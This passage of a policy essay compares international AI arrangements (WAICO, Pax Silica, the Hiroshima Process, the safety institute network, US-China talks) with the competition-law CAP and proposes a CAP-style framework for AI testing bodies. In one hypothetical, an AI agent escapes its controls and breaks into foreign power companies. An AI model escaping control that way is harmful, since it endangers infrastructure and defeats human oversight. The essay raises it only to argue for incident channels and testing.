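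Most members join for practical help. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programs, and it will give 30 countries its MAZU weather-warning system. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, describes three priorities: building skills, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations. In return, members pay annual dues.

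Safety is among WAICO's stated aims, but the agreement covers only civilian AI and does not create a permanent, independent scientific body. The organization intends to help align technical standards, which could include safety tests. For now, it places no requirements on DeepSeek or Moonshot beyond those in Chinese law.

WAICO's membership is large but not strong in AI. A Chinese research center estimated that the first 37 members had nearly half the world's people and land, though their share of people is closer to 40% according to UN population figures. No G7 or EU country has joined. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, which is probably most of what the members have combined.

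### Where governments cooperate on safety

Two older, less publicized arrangements come closer to safety oversight. In 2023, the G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under a program called the Hiroshima Process. Under the code, companies should test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect model weights and report serious incidents. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that support the process, which started with 49 countries and regions. A government joins by declaring its support. It can then take part in the discussions but takes on no legal duty.

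The code itself is for companies. Since 2025, the OECD has published reports in which developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describe how they follow it. These reports resemble the CAP's templates in that each company writes its own and no outside body checks whether it is true. They are useful for comparing companies' stated practices, but a government that joins the Friends Group does not promise to make its developers file one.

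The international network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested models together, partly to learn why two institutes can get different results from the same model. A government needs a competent technical body to contribute much, and most countries don't have one yet. Late in 2025, the members renamed the network to emphasize measurement and evaluation.

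The network gives members methods and contacts but does not entitle them to test a foreign company's closed models. China presented its counterpart to these institutes in February 2025, but that body was not among the network's founders.

The table compares the terms of the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Size | How a state joins | What it gets | What frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
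| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification (October 2026) | Ratify; countries that did not help draft it will need an invitation | Few exclusive benefits | Very little before release |
| Pax Silica | 21 members (June 2026) | Sign a non-binding declaration | Investment, faster shipping | Nothing |
| WAICO | 38 founding members (August 2026) | Accept the founding agreement | Training, technology, one vote | Nothing |
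| Hiroshima Process Friends Group | 49 countries and regions (May 2024) | Declare support | A place in discussions | Nothing binding; a voluntary code |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten members (November 2024) | Contribute a technical body | Shared methods and contacts | Nothing; testing needs their consent |

### What the United States and China have agreed

No arrangement in the table includes both the United States and China, but the two countries have been talking directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

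The channel would let each government warn the other of a serious AI incident before a misunderstanding turned into a security crisis. For example, if an American company's AI agent escaped its controls and began breaking into Chinese power companies, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack unless Washington warned it. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the channel in September, but that it was still not operating in mid-November. Until then, the two sides had relied largely on senior officials contacting one another. Bessent said they would use the coming talks in Shenzhen to work out how to exchange warnings and share ways of testing advanced AI.

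President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen later that week. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

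The two countries have therefore put little of their agreement in writing, and the most specific promise comes from one American official's description. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. That was still a shared statement, not a treaty, and neither side could check whether the other kept to it.

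Other countries cannot join an agreement like the one Bessent described, because they would have no text to accept and no depositary to notify, and could not tell exactly what they were promising. Neither government appears to have invited other countries into the incident channel. That is understandable for something like a hotline, where a few trusted officials need to reach each other quickly.

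A channel between only the United States and China could still help other governments. If American and Chinese officials agreed on what counts as a serious incident and what a warning should contain, other countries could adopt the same format, as in the gradual route that Scher and colleagues sketched. Shared testing methods would be even more useful, because the safety institutes could compare their results with China's. Both depend on written definitions and methods, which the two governments have not published.

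### Are the groupings rivals or first steps?

China's Foreign Ministry criticized the San Francisco Declaration the day after its announcement. VOA reports that spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups. China has an interest in this argument, since Pax Silica aims to reduce its members' dependence on Chinese minerals and technology. The State Department said at the launch that the initiative did not aim to isolate any country.

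A draft State Department letter supports the Chinese complaint. Reuters saw the draft, which is addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement, and The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* describes its contents. Without naming China, the letter warns that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. An unnamed US official said its point was that "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first.

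Kazakhstan is the country most likely to test this policy. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and Reuters knew of no other country in both. WAICO's rules allow members to belong to both. Sytnik notes that the American threat is still a draft political demand, not an established procedure for expulsion. Carrying out the threat would also harm American interests, because the United States wanted Kazakhstan in Pax Silica for its critical minerals.

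Other governments seem to be trying to avoid the choice. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, has been considering an invitation to WAICO, while Bangladesh has settled for observer status there. Seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, signed the WAICO agreement, but Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, their declaration welcomed China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO.

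The division could make it harder to agree on limits for frontier AI, because an agreement would need members from both sides. The United Arab Emirates (in Pax Silica) and Malaysia (in WAICO) both have large data centers where foreign developers can rent chips. If Malaysia had to give up Chinese technology and training to cooperate with the United States, it might refuse to join an agreement it would otherwise accept.

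But governments will join both American- and Chinese-backed projects when nobody forces them to choose. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement. Kenya was an early member of the network of safety institutes and a founder of WAICO. Vietnam signed the American-led Artemis Accords three months after it signed up to WAICO. None of these countries builds frontier AI, though, and Washington may object less to such combinations than to one involving critical minerals.

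There is also evidence that the United States and China can keep their rivalry separate from AI safety. American officials announced the San Francisco Declaration four days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, however, China signed the statement and the United States refused. Still, joining Pax Silica or WAICO does not give a state any safety duties that would conflict with a later agreement on incidents or testing.

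The same lack of duties makes it hard to see either grouping as a first step toward oversight. A shared agreement would need inspectors, agreed tests and a habit of reporting bad news, and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO is building these. The network of safety institutes has started developing common tests, but without China. The talks between the United States and China involve the right two countries, but have yet to produce a working channel. So far, Pax Silica and WAICO look more like rivals for technology and influence than groups that could combine into a future safety agreement.

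Rivalry between the United States and China may also lead governments to demand more for joining later agreements. Kazakhstan can hope for American investment through one grouping and Chinese technology through the other, and neither requires it to supervise a developer. A government used to such offers will probably want considerably more before it opens its data centers to foreign inspectors. If the United States and China jointly founded a safety agreement, they could stop competing for members and make every government the same offer.

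## Where does the competition-law record fail to carry over to AI oversight?

Competition agencies joined the CAP under conditions that mostly don't hold for AI, and the differences matter more as an agreement demands more. Competition law is still an attractive comparison because no open AI arrangement yet makes governments supervise frontier developers, so predictions about whether states would join one have to draw on another field. Competition agencies supervise multinationals without a world authority, and dozens of them joined the CAP within four months.

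### Writing down what agencies already did

Most agencies could sign the CAP without changing anything, because its text described what they already did. Many of its principles nonetheless sound demanding, beginning with the words "Each Participant will".

Oversight of frontier AI has only the beginnings of a common practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS covering developments up to June 2026, compares nine sets of rules: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that 20 companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with parts removed), assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them.

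Frontier AI rules differ on whether outsiders should check developers' work. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Illinois kept its requirement. The EU code also has one, but it exempts developers whose models resemble one already considered safe, or who can't find qualified evaluators.

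They also differ in which models they cover. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations. California and New York start at 10^26 and cover only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above the higher threshold and about 15 were between the two, so the EU's threshold covers roughly six times as many models. None of the nine texts comes from the Chinese government.

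Founders could probably collect signatures quickly for the four shared measures, as the CAP's founders did for theirs. If they added outside testing, they would be asking governments to accept a disputed norm and join an agreement at the same time. No agency that completed a CAP template declared a limitation, but if an AI agreement allowed limitations, many governments would declare one on the provision that mattered most.

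### Fifteen years of preparation

The ICN developed the CAP slowly. As O'Brien recounts, it issued recommendations on fair merger reviews in 2003 and 2004, and on transparency in cases against dominant firms in 2008. The OECD held three discussions of fair procedure between 2010 and 2012 and found broad consensus. The ICN then studied the practices of more than 60 agencies, published detailed guidance in 2015 and agreed on general principles in 2018. The CAP opened in 2019.

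AI testing bodies have had much less time, since their network first met in November 2024. But they may not need 15 years. The ICN issued its first eight principles on merger review in 2002, a year after its founding, and CSIS dates most of the convergence on AI safety frameworks to between the fall of 2023 and 2025.

The bigger difficulty is that AI keeps changing after an agreement is made, whereas a hearing that was fair in 2003 would still have been fair in 2019. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over four years, the longest gap the CAP allows between reviews, it would fall by a factor of 81. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

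A state that joined an AI agreement in its fourth year would therefore mainly be accepting a procedure for changing the technical rules. Competition agencies hardly had to think about such a procedure when they signed the CAP, but it could easily be the first thing a government asks about when considering an AI agreement.

### The price of joining

Joining the CAP required little more than two forms. The American government seems to have seen even mild AI oversight as a greater burden. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the White House considered an order requiring developers to show that such models were safe before releasing them. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. CSIS attributes the administration's general reluctance to fear of slowing American companies in a race with China.

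Limits on training would be a far greater burden. Scher and colleagues, who support such limits, acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments would also have to consider military advantage, which was not a factor in decisions about whether companies may see the evidence against them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, expect that some countries may even accept worse AI at home if this keeps them ahead of their rivals.

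A government that cares mainly about being ahead is hard to compensate, because it counts a rival's gain as its own loss. In the ten-state example, the chance to race ahead of restrained members raised the inducement that the last holdout needed from 2.5 to 7. The CAP grew with hardly any inducement, so its growth does not show how large an inducement an AI agreement would need.

### Who can sign

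The head of a competition agency could join the CAP without asking a parliament or the defense ministry. AI testing bodies have some of this freedom. By mid-2026 CAISI, the American testing center, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release.

On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked everyone except US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If CAISI had promised a week earlier to give a foreign counterpart access to them, it could not have kept that promise.

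Security officials are involved in AI oversight because the same AI can be both useful and dangerous. Software that predicts protein shapes helps researchers find drugs, but could also help someone develop a biological weapon. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that allies are best placed to cooperate deeply, and that any wider group will have less common ground.

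Heads of government have one advantage over agency heads: they can offer chips or lower tariffs in return for a signature. But each item in the bargain gives another ministry a reason to object, and the next leader may not want the bargain. The US Justice Department has co-chaired the CAP under Trump, Biden and Trump again, probably because so few politicians have reason to care about it. The American AI Safety Institute, by contrast, had "safety" removed from its name in its second year.

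### What a holdout can do

When a competition agency stays outside the CAP, most of the harm falls on the companies it investigates. Some of it can spread, and Lucey cites Hollman and Kovacic's argument that multinationals may feel compelled to adapt everywhere to a large economy's poor practices. But China's absence from the CAP does not prevent Australia or Brazil from giving companies a fair hearing.

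An agreement to limit training lacks this protection, because one capable holdout could build the system that the members had agreed not to build. The CAP's founders could open registration and wait to see who joined, but the founders of an agreement on limits would have to identify the essential states and reach terms with them before inviting the rest.

### Acting alone against foreign companies

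Competition agencies can also tolerate holdouts because they don't need a foreign agency's permission to protect their own markets. A country's laws usually apply only within its borders, but under effects-based jurisdiction, an authority may also act against conduct abroad that harms its market. If three manufacturers meet in Singapore and agree to raise the price of a component they sell in Germany, the European Commission can fine all three, even if none has its headquarters in Europe.

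An American court took this approach in a 1945 case about aluminum. In 1988 the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's power over foreign wood-pulp producers, on the narrower ground that they had put their price agreement into effect inside the European Community.

This power depends on what a company stands to lose in the authority's market. Lucey, drawing on the legal scholar David Gerber, notes that in practice it belongs mainly to the United States and, to a lesser extent, the EU. It also creates conflicts without a good way to settle them. American officials had accepted Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and General Electric's planned purchase of Honeywell in 2001. The European Commission objected to the first deal and blocked the second, although all four companies were American. Afterwards the two sides developed regular consultation.

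The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, which can cover a developer anywhere in the world if its system affects the EU market. How well the rule works depends on what the developer is doing.

The threat of exclusion from a market works best against a company that sells access to a model. The EU can make safety tests a condition of sale, and a developer that wants European customers has to comply. But the developer can also leave the European market. According to Lancieri and colleagues, both Apple and Meta have held back new AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation.

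The EU has much less control over training that happens elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues compare this with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where this was legal, and showed extracts to Europeans without becoming liable in Europe for the scanning. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU, so developers have a reason to train abroad. If a developer keeps a dangerous model for its own use, there may be no European sales to block.

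Open release is harder still. Suppose a company with no office or assets in Europe publishes the weights of a model that fails the EU's tests. The Commission could order it to stop and fine it, but would struggle to collect the fine. It could still act against European businesses that built products on the model. Prices can fall again after a cartel ends, but nobody could recall the copies of the model that thousands of people would already have downloaded.

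Competition authorities could do so much alone that governments never badly needed a treaty. Governments worried about dangerous training runs have more reason to want one, because acting alone fails at that stage. Once models are on sale, the EU can insist on tests whether or not anyone else joins an agreement, but Uruguay can't, since few developers would change a model to keep Uruguayan customers. Small countries would therefore gain most from a group that tested models on behalf of all its members.

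### Secrets and inspectors

Compliance with competition procedures is easier to check than compliance with rules on AI training. A lawyer can compare an agency's CAP template with the law it describes, and the International Competition Network warns that the template is no substitute for that law. Every investigation also involves a company that knows whether it saw the evidence and can complain if it didn't. A training run takes place inside a data center, with no comparable party to notice a violation and complain, and someone can copy the weights and take them elsewhere when it ends.

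Cartels are secret too, but competition agencies uncover them with leniency programs like Japan's, which make every member worry that another will confess first. Reiko Aoki, the Japanese commissioner, said in the ICN's 2021 report that successful leniency applications played a part in more than 80% of the cartel cases in which Japan took legal measures from 2006 to 2016.

This method would carry over to AI only in part. A cartel needs at least two companies, and any of them can report the others. A single developer can carry out a secret training run, but it still needs chips, electricity and skilled people, so an AI agreement could reward a data-center operator or an engineer who reported the run. Seven of the nine frameworks in the CSIS study already protect employees who report dangers or violations.

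Informers would not be enough for two governments that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips, using sales records and data on power consumption. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually do some of this work, but remote checks are still at an early stage. Scher and colleagues also reject a system in which countries volunteer their own chips for monitoring, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

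Inspection on this scale gives states a reason not to join. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how states could make agreements about advanced AI credible, describes a trade-off between security and transparency. Monitoring that reassures the other members may also reveal sensitive information. An inspector who confirms that a cluster is not training a forbidden model will probably learn where it is and how many chips it has, and perhaps what the military uses it for. A state accepts this exposure as soon as it joins, but benefits only if the other members are equally open.

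The article's solution is to build AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. States would then have less need to monitor each other's use of agents. But a rival would still want proof that the deployed agents worked this way. The proposal also concerns how states use deployed agents, so it would not by itself expose a secret training run.

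Founders can't solve the problem by leaving out verification, because in the ten-state example a member that cheated in secret did better than one that complied. With light inspection, more states would join, but each would have less reason to believe that the others were complying.

### The case for learning from competition agencies anyway

A defender of the comparison could accept these differences and reply that agency networks were never meant to replace treaties. Lucey presents the ICN as a source of ideas for other fields of international trade law where a global regime is unattainable. In her view, officials who meet repeatedly and write guidance together come to trust each other and form an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts whose knowledge influences policymakers. Where common rules are too ambitious, she suggests starting by collecting and sharing studies.

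AI policy already has a community like this. CSIS thinks the frameworks it compared are similar largely because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a California bill in 2024 and then chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and a report for California's governor. This is good evidence that Lucey's mechanism can operate quickly in AI. But these people mostly worked in Europe and the United States, and CSIS notes that people from poorer countries were conspicuously absent.

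A network also does useful work in an ordinary year. According to the ICN, more than 180 people from 41 countries attended its cartel workshop in Seoul in November 2025. The ICN's group for technologists has shown members AI tools that some agencies have built, and it plans to turn agencies' published decisions into a machine-readable database. AI testing bodies could similarly share tools and results without waiting for a treaty.

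Kerry and colleagues would rely on many overlapping networks instead of one central authority. They argue that if one body stalls, others can continue, and that no single body could keep up with AI. They compare this with the internet, which no central body governs, but concede that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to it later. That precedent is worrying for AI, because its worst accidents might be irreversible.

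Lancieri and colleagues doubt that governments will broadly harmonize their AI rules unless they come to see AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. They expect mostly separate national rules, with occasional bursts of cooperation. Yet their account of the ICN gives some reason to hope that countries could agree on testing methods. The United States promoted competition networks after conflicting merger reviews became expensive. A developer that has to pass different tests in five countries would have a similar reason to lobby for one set of methods.

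Involving AI developers could cause problems, however. The ICN's outside advisers include lawyers whose clients face investigation, and Lucey, herself an adviser, worries that people may see this as privileged access. A few companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. A testing network could hardly manage without these companies' help, and would find it harder than the ICN does to stay independent of them.

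Voluntary practice may not become binding over time, although it did in the EU. The European Commission used to accept companies' promises about their future conduct without a firm legal basis, which caused problems when companies broke them. A regulation that took effect in 2004 gave it express power to accept commitments. But the Commission could already rely on courts and impose fines. The ICN can do neither, and its recommendations are still voluntary after 25 years.

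### How much carries over at each level of obligation

The competition record is most useful for agreements to share information. The ICN's merger and cartel frameworks, with their contact lists, would be a good model for an incident network, and a holdout would leave a gap in the database without making it worthless. The network's founders would still have to reconcile existing reporting rules. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days after a death. The definitions differ even more. The EU counts a single death as a serious incident, while American state laws define a catastrophe as something on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials could settle these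 differences in a technical annex.

The competition-law record carries over only partly to common oversight. A testing body can usually share its methods on its own authority, but it can't give itself the right to examine unreleased models. While testing remains voluntary, the body can keep its promises to foreign partners only if its developers cooperate. The CAP is a less useful precedent here than the 2020 arrangement among six competition agencies, which combined a non-binding memorandum with a model for binding agreements. Testing bodies could likewise start exchanging methods now and agree on access to unreleased models once their legislatures have given them the power.

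Almost none of the conditions that made the CAP easy to join would hold for an agreement to limit AI training. The nuclear treaty is a much closer comparison, because it relies on inspectors and some states have persistently refused to join.

### A CAP for AI testing bodies

Suppose the AI testing bodies of Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States opened a framework modeled on the CAP. Any public body that tests frontier models could join by sending a form and naming a contact. Each body would commit only itself, so no parliament would have to vote.

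Some testing bodies are teams inside a ministry and might lack the legal capacity to sign. The CAP lets an agency in that position take part by sending a side letter that declares its support for the principles. The founders of an AI agreement would need to be more careful about copying the CAP's "customs territory" wording, which would let Taiwan join and might keep China out.

Within six months, each participant would publish a template like the International Competition Network's *CAP Template* (2019), with an entry for each principle. Most of the principles carry over to AI oversight quite easily.

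| CAP principle | What an AI testing body would explain | Who could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Whether foreign and domestic developers face the same tests | Developers that compare their experiences |
| Transparency | What law or contract gives it access, and to which models | Anyone, if the document is public |
| Investigative process | What tools and how many attempts it gives a model | Another body with access to the same model |
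| Reasonable timing | How long before release it begins testing | The developer |
| Confidentiality | How it protects model weights and dangerous results | Almost nobody outside |
| Conflicts of interest | Whether its staff own shares in the developers they test | Journalists and auditors, in part |
| Opportunity to respond | Whether a developer can see and dispute a finding | The developer |
| Written decisions | Which findings it publishes and which it withholds | Readers, but only for what it publishes |
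| Independent review | Whether a court can overturn an order to delay a release | Lawyers and courts |

The entry on tools and attempts would be useful at once. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. The British body gives it one attempt and reports a success rate of 10%. The Japanese body gives it ten attempts, counts any success, and reports about 65% if the attempts are independent. A minister who saw only the two figures might think that one body was incompetent or that the developer had supplied different models. An official with both templates could see in a few minutes that the bodies had allowed different numbers of attempts.

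If the templates did not explain a difference, either body could ask for a dialogue. CAP dialogues are general, but testers would often need to exchange the exact prompts and settings they used. O'Brien warned that one-to-one dialogues might be slow to produce a common understanding among all CAP participants. The AI bodies could avoid this by publishing a short note on method after each dialogue, without naming the model.

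An AI framework should also use a different timetable from the CAP's. CAP participants update their templates "as needed", and by 2025 the ICN was emailing them to encourage updates. An AI template could expire, perhaps six months after publication, unless the participating body renewed it, and the website could mark expired templates as out of date.

The AI framework could offer a better reason to join than the CAP does. Anyone can read the CAP's templates, so outsiders get most of the benefit. Test questions lose much of their value once developers can train models on them, so testing bodies have good reason to keep them private, and participants could share them only with each other. This would attract bodies that lack the staff to write their own. However, the American and Chinese governments would be unlikely to exchange detailed questions about making a biological weapon, which are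 dangerous in themselves. The participants could share ordinary tests of hacking and reliability with all members, and leave the most sensitive tests to pairs of countries that trust each other.

Such a framework, with perhaps a dozen active members, could give officials someone to call after an incident, make test results easier to compare, and let a country like Kenya use other countries' work. If participants declared their limitations honestly, the declarations would also show which governments have no legal power to examine a model before release. The framework would cost very little, and China's testing body could take part without its government accepting any limit on Chinese developers.

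The framework could not show whether a body had received the right model, since a developer might submit one version in March and release a stronger one under the same name in June. If the body was free to withhold its findings, the framework also could not show whether a government had acted on a bad result.

Above all, such an agreement would cover only the models that developers chose to submit or were legally required to submit. Suppose a company secretly trained a much more capable model and used it only for its own research. Its national testing body could have an accurate template and excellent methods and still know nothing about the model. If a foreign counterpart heard a rumor and asked for a dialogue, the body could truthfully reply that it had no record of such a model.
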